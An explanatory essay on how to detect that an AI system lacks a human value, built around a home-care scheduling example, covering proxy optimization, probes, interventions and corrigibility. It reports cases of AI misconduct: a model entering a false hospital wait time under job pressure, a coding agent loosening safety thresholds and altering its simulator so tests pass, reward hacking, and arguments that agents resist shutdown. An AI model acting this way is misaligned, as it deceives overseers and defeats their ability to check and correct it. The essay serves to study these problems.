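# How to detect that an AI system lacks a value humans hold

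## What does it mean for an AI system to lack a value?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want and value. Much of it focuses on systems that pursue something harmful, but a system can also do harm because something people care about plays no part, or far too small a part, in its decisions. This kind of omission is hard to find, because a researcher who searches the system for bad goals may find only reasonable ones.

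A hypothetical home-care agency uses a program to plan its nurses' visits to elderly patients. The program weighs cost, punctuality and medical need. It gives no weight to whether patients have company, although for some of them the nurse is their only visitor all week.

### A score with a missing term

A simple way to describe how such a program chooses is to suppose that it gives every possible schedule x a score and picks the schedule with the highest one:

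score(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + w₃f₃(x) + …

Each fᵢ measures one consideration, and its weight wᵢ sets how much that consideration counts. Let the three measures run from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), and let the weights be 3 for low cost, 2 for punctuality and 5 for medical need. The agency can choose a schedule with long visits or one with short visits.

| Schedule | Low cost | Punctuality | Medical need met | Score | Company (no weight) |
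|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long visits | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Short visits | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 0.2 |

The program picks the short visits. If its score included company with a weight of 2, the long visits would win by 10.1 to 9.6, but they would lose at any weight below about 1.3. So a program can have a term for company and still neglect it by giving it too little weight. The formula doesn't determine the right weight, which has to come from patients, families and nurses, who may disagree about it.

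A wrong value, unlike a missing one, shows up in the formula as something a reader can object to. The score might include a term that should not be there, such as how seldom a patient complains. Or it might give company a weight of −2, perhaps because patients with company had longer and more expensive visits in the records the program learned from. When a value is missing, the reader sees cost, punctuality and medical need and approves of all three, but w₄ is zero or f₄ does not exist.

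The two errors also produce different behavior. When company doesn't interfere with a program's other goals, a program with a negative weight on company would still keep patients alone, whereas patients of a program with no weight on it get company by accident. An omission can therefore go unnoticed until the neglected value conflicts with something the program does weigh.

Researchers use weighted sums of this kind to describe the choices of AI models. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) further trained the language models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. Each agent scored its options on five attributes (such as an apartment's floor area or ceiling height), with random weights between −100 and 100. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression, a statistical method, to estimate the weights that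 best accounted for those choices. The estimates correlated with the agents' weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

That is encouraging, because it means outsiders can recover weights from behavior alone. But the options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers knew which five. A regression of this kind estimates weights only for the attributes it includes, so it could show a weight of zero for company only if someone had thought to include it.

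### Inside the network

A neural network need not contain such a sum. It is a long series of arithmetic steps that training has adjusted, and none of those steps is labeled "medical need, weight 5". To ask whether a value is missing from a network, researchers need a way to examine what it computes, which is what interpretability research studies.

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction (a particular combination of the numbers), that corresponds to one concept. A concept is anything a model can represent, such as loneliness, whether or not it affects what the model does. Early researchers looked for concepts in single neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how evidence that many neurons can jointly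 carry a concept led researchers to look for directions instead, and to build tools such as sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features from the activations.

A probe is a small classifier that detects a named concept in a network's activations. To build one for the scheduling program, a researcher would collect records of patients with and without company, run them through the program, save the activations and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also succeeds on new records, the activations contain information about company. An intervention tests whether a feature affects the output by removing, adding or scaling it while the network is running.

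Hu and colleagues insist on separating evidence from probes and evidence from interventions. A successful probe shows that a network represents something, but not whether any later computation uses it. An intervention that changes the output shows that the feature matters, but not what it does. If an intervention changes nothing, the feature may still matter, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the part that the researcher removed. A concern here means a concept that affects the model's decisions, so that changing the concept can change the choice. Showing that a model has a concern therefore requires an intervention or a change in the input, and a probe alone is not enough.

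Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used a probe and an intervention to study something very like a score, the strength of a language model's preference for each task. They had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks thousands of times and estimated the strength of its preferences from those choices. A probe on the model's activations then predicted these preferences for unseen tasks, with a correlation of about 0.87. For the intervention, they added the probe's direction to the activations on the words of one task and subtracted it from those on the words of the other. Depending on the sign and strength of this change, the chance that the model picked the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

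So at least one model has something like an overall score, and researchers can find it. But the score they found is a total that does not separate into a term for cost and a term for company, and a network could compute such a total without representing each factor separately. Reading the total from the scheduling program would show that it prefers short visits, but not that loneliness had no effect on that preference.

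### How a value can be missing

An AI system lacks a value most completely when it has no concept of the thing valued, which means that f₄ does not exist in the formula. If the scheduling program takes in only addresses, drug lists and staff hours, it may be unable to tell a lonely patient from any other. Its activations would then contain no feature for company that a probe could detect or an intervention could remove. A probe may still succeed by detecting something that tends to go with company, such as the number of people at an address. A probe may also fail even when the concept is present, because the researcher trained it on poor examples or looked in the wrong layer. A complete lack of the concept seems unlikely in a large language model, whose training text often discusses loneliness. It is more likely in a narrow program, or for a concern that people have seldom written about.

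A model may instead have the concept and give it no weight, so that f₄ exists and w₄ is zero. A probe for company would then succeed, but removing the feature would not change the schedule. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) gives a clear example from very small networks trained on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), to predict which bracket closes next. A probe could read depth, the number of brackets still open, from the activations, and on the harder versions of the task its estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Yet removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy at all on those versions. Blocking the network's link from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about 1.

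Even this example needs a caveat, because Sharma and colleagues found that the depth and distance directions did take part in the computation when they intervened at a different point, inside the step that determines where the network attends. A finding of "no weight" always applies to a particular intervention at a particular place.

A model can likewise represent a moral concept without using it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examines how four language models come to refuse requests. In one of them, OLMo, the decision to refuse depends on a narrow representation of harm, although the model represents a much broader range of moral content. OLMo could therefore represent a consideration other than harm without that consideration affecting whether it refuses. The evidence for this pattern came from interventions in OLMo but only from correlations in a second model.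 A third model drew on broad moral content when refusing, and the results for the fourth were unclear. Refusal is also only one of many decisions a model makes, so a concept that doesn't affect refusal may affect others.

An omission is hardest to catch by testing when the concept affects decisions in only some situations. Suppose the scheduling program gives weight to company in ordinary weeks but not when three nurses are off sick. Its activations would represent company in both kinds of week, but intervening on that representation would change the schedule only in ordinary weeks. A tester who tried only ordinary weeks would correctly conclude that the program gives weight to company in those weeks, but would miss that it stops doing so during a shortage.

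*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests language models for something close to this. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office, and the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The state pays a bonus for anything under 30, and the bonus funds Dana's job. When asked as an outside observer what figure Dana should enter, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently chose the honest one. When placed in Dana's role, it entered a false figure of 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. When the scenario left out the bonus and the threat to the job, the model no longer usually entered the false figure. Across the screened scenarios, the model took the option it had judged wrong about one time in five, which was more often than in the matching versions without pressure.

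Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same gap, but Tulu 3, which Ai2 trained from the same Llama-3.1 base weights with a different recipe, did not. In both models that had the gap, reasoning about the stakes before acting moved the model's choice closer to its own judgment.

This behavior could mean that honesty loses its weight under pressure. It could also mean that honesty keeps its full weight and the bonus outweighs it, in which case the system gives too much weight to the bonus, or too little to honesty in all situations. Choices alone do not easily separate these explanations. A researcher would have to vary how much honesty is at stake while keeping the pressure on, and see whether the choice ever changes.

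### Correction helps only if someone notices

If omissions are hard to see in advance, one might settle for a system that lets people fix them later. A system that accepts correction and shutdown is called corrigible. The usual definition comes from Nate Soares and colleagues, who set out four conditions in 2015, which Thorstad (2026) restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

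Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, warns that training may leave a model with flawed values that the model is unaware of. It asks the models not to undermine human oversight, so that people can correct such flaws. It also concedes that the good behavior of an AI that always submitted to correction would be "contingent on the goodness (and efficacy)" of the efforts to correct it.

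Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make the dependence exact. They prove that a system benefits its user, or at least does no net harm in expectation, if three things hold:

- It is obedient, meaning that it shuts down when the human asks.
- It ensures that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting the system continue is worse in expectation than stopping it.
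- It is cautious, meaning that stopping it does not itself do net harm.

The proof has two cases. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the system to stop, and the obedient system does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and stopping does no net harm, so continuing does none either. If the human isn't vigilant, the first case fails however obedient the system is, because the human may not ask it to stop.

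A missing value undermines that step. The agency's manager sees lower costs and punctual nurses, and the program would accept a correction at any moment, but nothing on the manager's screen shows that it needs one. The manager's sincere satisfaction does not count as vigilance, because Carey and Everitt compute the expectation from how the situation really works. A manager who wrongly believes that patients are doing well therefore does not meet the condition.

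According to a standard argument, capable AI agents will resist shutdown because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences and well-being, and that these can conflict with self-preservation. Anyone who concludes that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions are leading to catastrophe must assume that the agents lack such goals or that other goals often outweigh them. If Thorstad is right, whether a system accepts shutdown may depend in part on whether it lacks values like these.

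### Omission bias and encoded absences

Two established terms sound like the problem described here but mean something else. The first is omission bias, a term from psychology. Baron and Ritov's *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* defines it as a preference for harm caused by omissions over equal or lesser harm caused by acts. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked students about a tennis player who hopes that a pepper allergy will weaken an opponent before a final. In one version the player recommends the dressing that contains the pepper, and in another the opponent orders it unprompted and the player says nothing. The intention and the stomach ache are the same in both, but subjects often rated the silence as less immoral in such cases.

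Omission bias adds a penalty to the formula for any option that requires acting. This penalty arguably should not be there. Spranca and colleagues hold that the distinction between acting and not acting is irrelevant when intentions and consequences are equal, though some philosophers disagree. From the outside, the bias can look just like a missing concern. A scheduling program that gives full weight to a patient's need for company, but penalizes changes to a standing schedule, will also leave a lonely patient alone.

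Swapping the default separates the two programs. If the schedule with long visits is the standing one, the reluctant program will keep it, while the program that gives no weight to company will replace it with the cheaper one. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on the same principle. In one scenario a friend can put down a badly injured deer. One version asks whether to tell the friend to go ahead, and the other asks whether to stop a friend who is about to do it. A model that answers no both times has favored inaction, even though its two answers lead to opposite outcomes for the deer. Among eight models, the rate of answering no both times ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. These figures overstate how common the bias is in general, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated adherents of different moral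 philosophies disagreed. The average rate was 30% on the scenarios they kept and 17% on a random sample of their scenarios.

The other term, "encoded absence", comes from interpretability. In *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if its activation falls when the concept appears in the input. The paper's example is a network that recognizes Irish setters partly by the absence of other breeds' snouts. In that network, a neuron has a positive connection to a detector for a feature of setters and a negative connection to a detector for those snouts.

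Common explanation methods miss the concepts that suppress a neuron, because they look for the inputs that excite it most, and those inputs don't contain the suppressing concepts. Hesse and colleagues therefore search for the inputs that drive the neuron lowest. To check the result, they took the 100 images that most excited each neuron in an image classifier and pasted a small patch into a corner. In the network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a patch of the kind their search had found. They tested only image classifiers and leave language models to later work.

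An encoded absence consists of a detector for a concept and a negative connection leading from it. For example, the scheduling program might have a unit that becomes active when a patient has gone a week without visitors. Finding that unit would show that the program represents company, and would give some reason to think that company counts in its decisions. A program with no concept of company has neither the detector nor the connection, so a researcher who searched for the inputs that drive each of its units lowest would not find company among them.

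## Why could one missing value matter so much?

The home-care program neglects one thing and does the rest of its job well, but the harm might not stay small. The best-known argument for this concern is *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had in mind AI systems far more capable than a scheduler, whose goals would determine what the whole future contains.

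His conclusion is that such a future will hold almost nothing of worth unless those goals inherit human morals reliably and in detail, along with the standards by which people revise their morals. He gets there in four steps:

1. Human value has many dimensions, and there is more than one whose loss would by itself empty the future of value.
2. Valuable things come into being because some agent that values them acts to produce them.
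3. Human values are a product of human evolution and history, so other capable minds need not share them.
4. An agent that lacks a value has no motive to restore it. If that agent controls the future, the value never comes back.

He supports the first step with three imagined minds, each with nearly all human values. One lacks only boredom, the dislike of repetition. It finds the best experience and replays it forever, because by its standards the millionth replay is as good as the first.

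Another mind has the feelings people enjoy but doesn't want those feelings to refer to real things. It feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of this. The last mind places no value on subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible.

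All three are omissions rather than wrong values, since nothing these minds pursue is bad in itself. Yudkowsky also limits his claim, writing, "Not every single blow will shatter all value," but he doesn't say how to tell which losses would. The essay outlines its case more than it defends it, and refers readers to his many earlier posts for the rest. Nothing in the essay implies that a future without, say, nurses' company would be worthless.

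Some people would happily leave the future to strange beings with goals of their own, and they regard Yudkowsky's worry as provincial. He replies that these people still picture beings who are conscious, enjoy their lives, learn, and don't repeat one moment forever. Those are human values too, he argues, but so familiar that people no longer notice them. If he is right, a designer who lists what matters is especially likely to leave out the values that everyone takes for granted.

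### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this worry mathematically. It describes the state of the world by L attributes, each a number measuring something a person cares about. The person's true utility U, which measures how good the state is, rises with every attribute. A cost C also rises with every attribute, and because resources are scarce, only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

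The person cannot write down all of U, so they give the AI system a proxy for U that depends on only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world gradually, by any route, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy counts, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

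Suppose the home-care agency has 10 hours to spend on a patient, with *a* hours for tasks and *b* hours for company. The true value is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra hour of either kind is worth less than the one before, and the value falls without limit as either kind of time approaches zero. The program's proxy is ln *a*.

| Tasks, a (hours) | Company, b (hours) | Proxy, ln a | True value, ln a + ln b |
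|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

Up to the even split, the program's work helps the patient, and an agency that checked only this far would be pleased with it. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls. In the last row, the proxy rises by less than 0.01, the true value falls by about 2.3, and the patient is left with 36 seconds of company.

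Driving a neglected attribute to its minimum is not always disastrous, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the exact condition under which it is. For every utility level u, the set of states that are possible with the available resources and at least as good as u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exceed those resources or lower utility below u.

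If the condition holds for every u, every proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to u or lower, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. If the condition fails, this result is not guaranteed for at least one incomplete proxy.

The ten-hour example meets the condition if time is measured in logarithms, with p = ln a and q = ln b. Then U is p + q and the cost is e^p + e^q − 10. Neither p nor q can exceed ln 10, so if their sum is at least u, neither can be lower than u − ln 10, and the set is bounded. The example also shows how the proof works. Among all splits with a true value of at least 0, the one that scores best on the proxy gives about 9.9 hours to tasks. The program can still score higher by taking more time from company, but every split that scores higher has a true value below 0.

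Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but the proxy covers only two of these. Whichever two it covered, true utility rose, leveled off and then fell below its starting point.

### Which assumptions cause the collapse

The collapse happens only if company and tasks compete for the same hours. If nurses could talk with the patient during half of all task time, the program would fill the day with tasks and produce five hours of company by accident, for a true value of 3.91.

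It also requires a low floor. If a regulation guarantees the patient one hour of company, the program ends at nine hours of tasks and one of company, with a value of 2.20, which is well short of the best schedule but far from ruin. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) objects that the theorem guarantees harm only if floors are low enough, and real floors may not be. A patient who now gets three hours of tasks and two of company, and loses five hours to bad planning, has a value of 1.79 and would gain from the program with the one-hour floor.

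Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility that has a lowest possible value, although a proxy can do great damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. One can check this by replacing the true value v with 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which always lies between 0 and 1. The even split then scores 0.96 and the last row of the table scores 0.09, so the program still destroys most of the value even though the value can no longer fall without limit.

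Neth therefore proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds if some neglected attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than today. When it holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The patient with eight hours of company meets this condition even with the one-hour floor, since 2.20 is below 2.77, but the patient with the badly planned day does not. So how much an omission matters depends partly on how well people are already doing on what the system ignores. Like the original theorems, Neth's result describes where optimization ends but not how long it takes to get there.

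The logarithms also matter, because they mean that tasks can't replace company. If an hour of one were always worth an hour of the other, the true value would be a + b, every split would be worth 10, and neglecting company would do no harm. Yudkowsky's first step amounts to claiming that some human values are irreplaceable in this way. The theorem assumes something similar, but it can't show that this is true of any particular value.

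Finally, the program has to optimize hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when it doesn't. The agent starts from a harmless base policy and moves toward a higher proxy score, but is penalized for distance from the base. A number λ sets how hard it optimizes. If the base policy in the ten-hour example chooses every split with equal probability, the agent chooses each split with a probability proportional to a raised to the power λ. The average true value is 2.61 at λ = 0, 2.66 at λ = 0.5, 1.58 at λ = 9 and −0.59 at λ = 99.

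A little optimization pressure helps but a lot hurts, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They prove that some proxy, optimized with some level of pressure, will improve on the base policy however little information the designer can convey. They don't show that every proxy will, and in this example the gain is tiny.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) also favor limiting optimization. They point to quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of their options. A quantilizer that picked from the top tenth of splits would average 1.25 here. That is poor, but a full optimizer's result would have no lower limit.

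Marklund and colleagues also reach a pessimistic result about very capable agents, without listing any attributes. They ask how much information about the designer's preferences a fixed proxy that judges only outcomes must contain to be safe. Their lower bound multiplies two quantities. The first grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The second is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer must identify, given that most will turn out to be unattainable. They suggest the bound could be millions or billions of terabytes for an agent that maintains a company's software.

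In their example, a coding agent manages an energy grid, and its proxy counts outages and passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then changes the simulator so the tests still pass. A designer could patch this proxy after seeing the problem but could not list every such problem in advance.

The bound depends on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The requirement can remain just as large in a variant where outcomes come in groups of equal value. A model that has learned what people care about may generalize much better than either version assumes, but Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to later work.

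### Changing the proxy along the way

A proxy can be good for a while, so a designer might keep replacing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when this succeeds. It fails in the worst case, because a system could destroy a large amount of a neglected attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, and the person's only safe move is to switch the system off at once. They therefore assume an efficient system, which takes from neglected attributes only when doing so improves the proxy.

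They then define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility gained per unit of cost when that attribute rises slightly. In the ten-hour example, this is 1/a for tasks and 1/b for company. A patient with two hours of tasks and eight of company has sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.125, so the agency should reward tasks. At an even split, the two sensitivities are equal. If the program overshoots to eight hours of tasks, company has the higher sensitivity, so the agency should reward that instead.

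A proxy built from the most sensitive attributes will raise true utility near the current state. The agency can repeat these gains if it reviews the proxy often and the system changes the world slowly enough between reviews.

Another remedy is to forbid any change to the attributes that the proxy leaves out. Gains on the proxy are then real gains, but they can come only from cutting waste, such as hours lost to bad planning. Combining the two remedies works better. If the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy in each round, and the system holds all other attributes constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

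Neth objects that this requires someone to measure every attribute, know how much each one matters at the moment, and hold the others constant. A person who could do that would have little need for a proxy. The objection is stronger when a value has been omitted, because nobody can calculate how much company matters without having thought of it.

Neth suggests a less demanding approach, in which people run the best proxy they have, then stop and build another as soon as they sense that things are getting worse. This doesn't lead to the best outcome, but it avoids the collapse if people notice the decline in time and the system lets them switch it off. Carey and Everitt's proof also depends on a vigilant human and an obedient system.

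### Does a slight error lead to ruin?

Readers often take a broader lesson from Yudkowsky, that extreme optimization of slightly wrong values produces a worthless outcome. In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith looks for an argument that would support it. The closest one he finds is that two similar sets of values rank outcomes in much the same way in familiar situations, but the rankings no longer correlate across the far larger space that a powerful optimizer searches. The outcome that scores highest on the wrong values would then be no better, by the right ones, than an outcome picked at random, and almost any random arrangement of matter is worthless.

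Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because somebody still has to show when and why the correlation breaks down. In the ten-hour example, it breaks down at five hours of tasks, but we can easily see that only because the example states the true value.

The argument may also prove too much. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or bliss inside a machine that simulates a life. If small differences in values make a future worthless, Yudkowsky should find these people's ideal futures as worthless as a universe full of paperclips, and most people may have to find one another's ideal futures just as worthless.

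Carlsmith thinks nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. He still thinks many people with unchecked control would create a far better world than one full of paperclips, and that much of the danger in this scenario comes from giving any single agent that control. Ordinary life doesn't require everyone to share the same values, because nobody gets to optimize the world alone.

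That shifts the question from values toward power but doesn't settle it. Capable AI systems could upset the present balance, and Carlsmith notes that a world shared among many powerful systems is little comfort if none of them cares about people. An omission does less harm where others who care about the missing value can act. The home-care patient's daughter can complain, or she can change agencies if another one doesn't use the same program.

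Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, has questioned these examples because, as Carlsmith reports, each mind differs from people in a very specific way, having lost one whole dimension of value. In 2022 Grace argued that systems that learn from data don't usually fail like this. Grace's example was that a network that has learned to draw faces doesn't leave out a whole part, such as the nose. A system that learned values from a great deal of human behavior might likewise get all of them slightly wrong but omit none.

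In the ten-hour example, a program that maximized 2 ln a + ln b would give company half the weight it deserves. It would choose 6.7 hours of tasks and 3.3 of company, for a true value of 3.10, slightly below the best possible 3.22. To choose the schedule with six minutes of company, it would have to weigh tasks 99 times as heavily as company. In this model, a modest error in a weight does modest harm, but a weight close to zero makes the true value collapse.

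A defender of Yudkowsky has two replies. One is that a face generator produces typical faces, while an optimizer looks for whatever scores highest, so errors that rarely appear in typical samples can determine what it picks. Cross and colleagues prove an abstract version of this. Even if researchers verify that a system's values closely match human values almost everywhere, some catastrophic set of values would also pass that test, because it matches human values except for a narrow spike at the worst possible state. Their simplest case is a railroad junction with two trains and four possible switch settings. The system agrees with people on the three safe settings but gives its highest score to the one that causes a crash.

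The other reply is that a system can include every value and still trade them off badly. Cross and colleagues consider systems whose score rises with every attribute people care about. They show that if the attributes can't grow without limit, then for any state where no attribute can increase unless another decreases, however lopsided, some score of this kind ranks that state highest. In their example, a restaurant's purchasing system values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and can still sacrifice satisfaction completely.

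In the home-care example, a program that maximized 1.01a + b would give an hour of company almost as much weight as an hour of tasks. It would still schedule ten hours of tasks and no company, because its score has no diminishing returns. A researcher who checked only whether company had a weight would miss this problem.

These proofs show that catastrophic scores exist, but not that training produces them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spike as unnatural. The proofs therefore don't refute Grace, whose argument concerns the errors that learning tends to make in real systems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that when large models exploit a flawed proxy, the result "rarely looks like total task collapse". The models learn to look good under evaluation without meeting the real objective. This fits Grace's expectation that nothing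 obvious will be missing, but it also means that the absence of obvious defects is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

### Would a capable system get bored anyway?

Another objection is that some values don't need to be built in, because any capable system will develop them. Boredom seems a good candidate because it pushes people to try new things, some of which turn out to be better. A system that never tired of its current method might do badly at open-ended work.

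In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky agrees that a capable agent will explore, but says it will do so only as much as that serves its goals and will spend most of its time repeating the best option it has found.

Suppose a program picks an activity for a patient every afternoon. Enjoyment is scored from 0 to 1, a new activity is equally likely to score anywhere in that range, and the best one so far scores 0.9. The program lacks boredom, so it predicts that the same activity will score 0.9 every time. A new activity scores 0.5 on average, so trying one lowers expected enjoyment by 0.4 on the first afternoon. It has a one-in-ten chance of beating 0.9, and when it does, it scores 0.05 higher on average, so the expected gain is 0.005 on each later afternoon. Trying something new is therefore worthwhile only if more than 80 afternoons remain after this one. If the best activity so far scores 0.99,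 more than 9,800 afternoons must remain, which is almost 27 years.

The program looks curious at first and then schedules the same activity every afternoon. A bored patient would soon want a change, even to a slightly worse activity. In Yudkowsky's account, evolution gave people a desire for novelty because it helped them find better options, and people came to want novelty for its own sake.

Treating a means as an end can have large effects under optimization. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes an agent whose true reward comes only from a final goal, with a stepping stone on the way to it. If the proxy also rewards the stepping stone one-twentieth as much, the agent that maximizes its average proxy reward stays there forever, because moving on means a long wait before it can get any reward again. Evolution's proxy contained this kind of error, a desire for novelty,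 which people would not want corrected because it is now one of their values.

The reverse error matters more for omissions, because a system may treat something people value as only a means to another goal. The home-care program might schedule company because patients who chat with their nurse miss fewer appointments. It would then respond to loneliness in the records by scheduling long visits. Once the agency introduced automatic phone reminders that worked just as well, the program would cut the visits short. To learn whether the program values company for its own sake, a tester would have to remove the effect on attendance and see whether the long visits continue.

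## If we can name the concern, can we show that the model lacks it?

Suppose someone has thought to ask about company, perhaps after seeing it on a list of human values. The home-care agency has replaced its program with a language model that reads the nurses' notes on each patient and proposes a schedule, and the agency wants to know whether a patient's need for company affects the schedule. A tester can train a probe to detect the concept of company in the model's activations. The tester can also intervene on the feature for company, or edit the notes, and see whether the schedule changes.

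### Reading the concept from the activations

If the tester trains a probe for company on most of a few thousand notes and it sorts 95% of the remaining notes correctly, part of that score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that if the activations preserve everything in the note, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them.

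Their remedy was a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels, which it could do only by memorizing which word had which label. Subtracting accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real task gives what they called the probe's selectivity. They tried this on ELMo, an early language model, with parts of speech as the real task:

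| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score about equally well on the real task, but the large one can memorize almost anything, so its score of 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo.

The agency's tester could have the same problem if one patient's notes appear in both the training and test sets, because the probe may learn to recognize patients. A control task would give each patient a random label and use it for all of that patient's notes. If the probe predicts those labels too, its 95% score is suspect.

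*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) soon criticized control tasks, though it agrees that probes need a baseline. In real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible model for the control task just memorizes the label for each word. The baseline may be too easy and too unlike the real task. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the check on whether a probe has found real structure.

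A failed probe proves even less, because the tester may have looked in the wrong layer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes until it made no errors. Probes on the activations corresponding to the shapes did poorly in the early layers and passed 90% accuracy only in the final ones. A tester who had probed only the early layers would have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent number.

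The concept may also be there in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, includes a small example that can be applied to the patients. Suppose one number in the activations is 1 if the patient has had no visitors, −1 if the patient has a dog, and 0 if neither or both are true. Each condition is true of 5% of patients, independently. The best linear probe for "no visitors" accounts for only half of the variation, however rare the two conditions are. A slightly more complex rule, which counts any positive number as "no visitors" and ignores negative ones, accounts for about 95% and is wrong only for patients who have a dog and no visitors.

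The training examples may also be poor. If they describe every isolated patient as "lonely", the probe may learn to detect only that word and miss a note that says the neighbor used to come on Sundays.

Weak probes miss concepts that are present, and very strong ones can extract anything the model's activations imply, whether or not the model has worked it out. Saying that a model has no concept of company means that every reasonable probe would fail to find it at every layer, but a tester can only report the probes that did fail. The claim is easiest to believe when the input itself rules the concept out.

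### Changing the feature

When a probe succeeds, we still need to check whether the model uses the information the probe reads, because often it doesn't. Shi and colleagues note that a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe picked out the right answer on 73.9% of the trials where the language model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

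To test whether the model uses the company direction, the tester can remove it or try activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another. For example, the tester can copy activations from the run on a patient who lives with a daughter into the run on an otherwise similar patient who lives alone. Either way, the tester repeats the test with a random direction of the same size, since any large enough disturbance may change the output.

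Using the probe's own direction for this is risky because the features a probe relies on may not be the ones that drive the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a probe that detects whether a statement is true to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into thousands of features, then ranked the features by how strongly the probe relied on each and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

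They then removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "true" or "false" every time, so the flips did not mean it had broken down. Most flips went from true to false (86, versus 4 the other way, in a set of 800 statements), as one would expect after removing a signal in favor of "true".

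For the agency, this means a probe for company could rely mostly on details that correlate with living alone, such as being widowed, while the model uses something else to schedule visits. Removing the features the probe relies on most might then leave the schedule unchanged, even though the model does take company into account.

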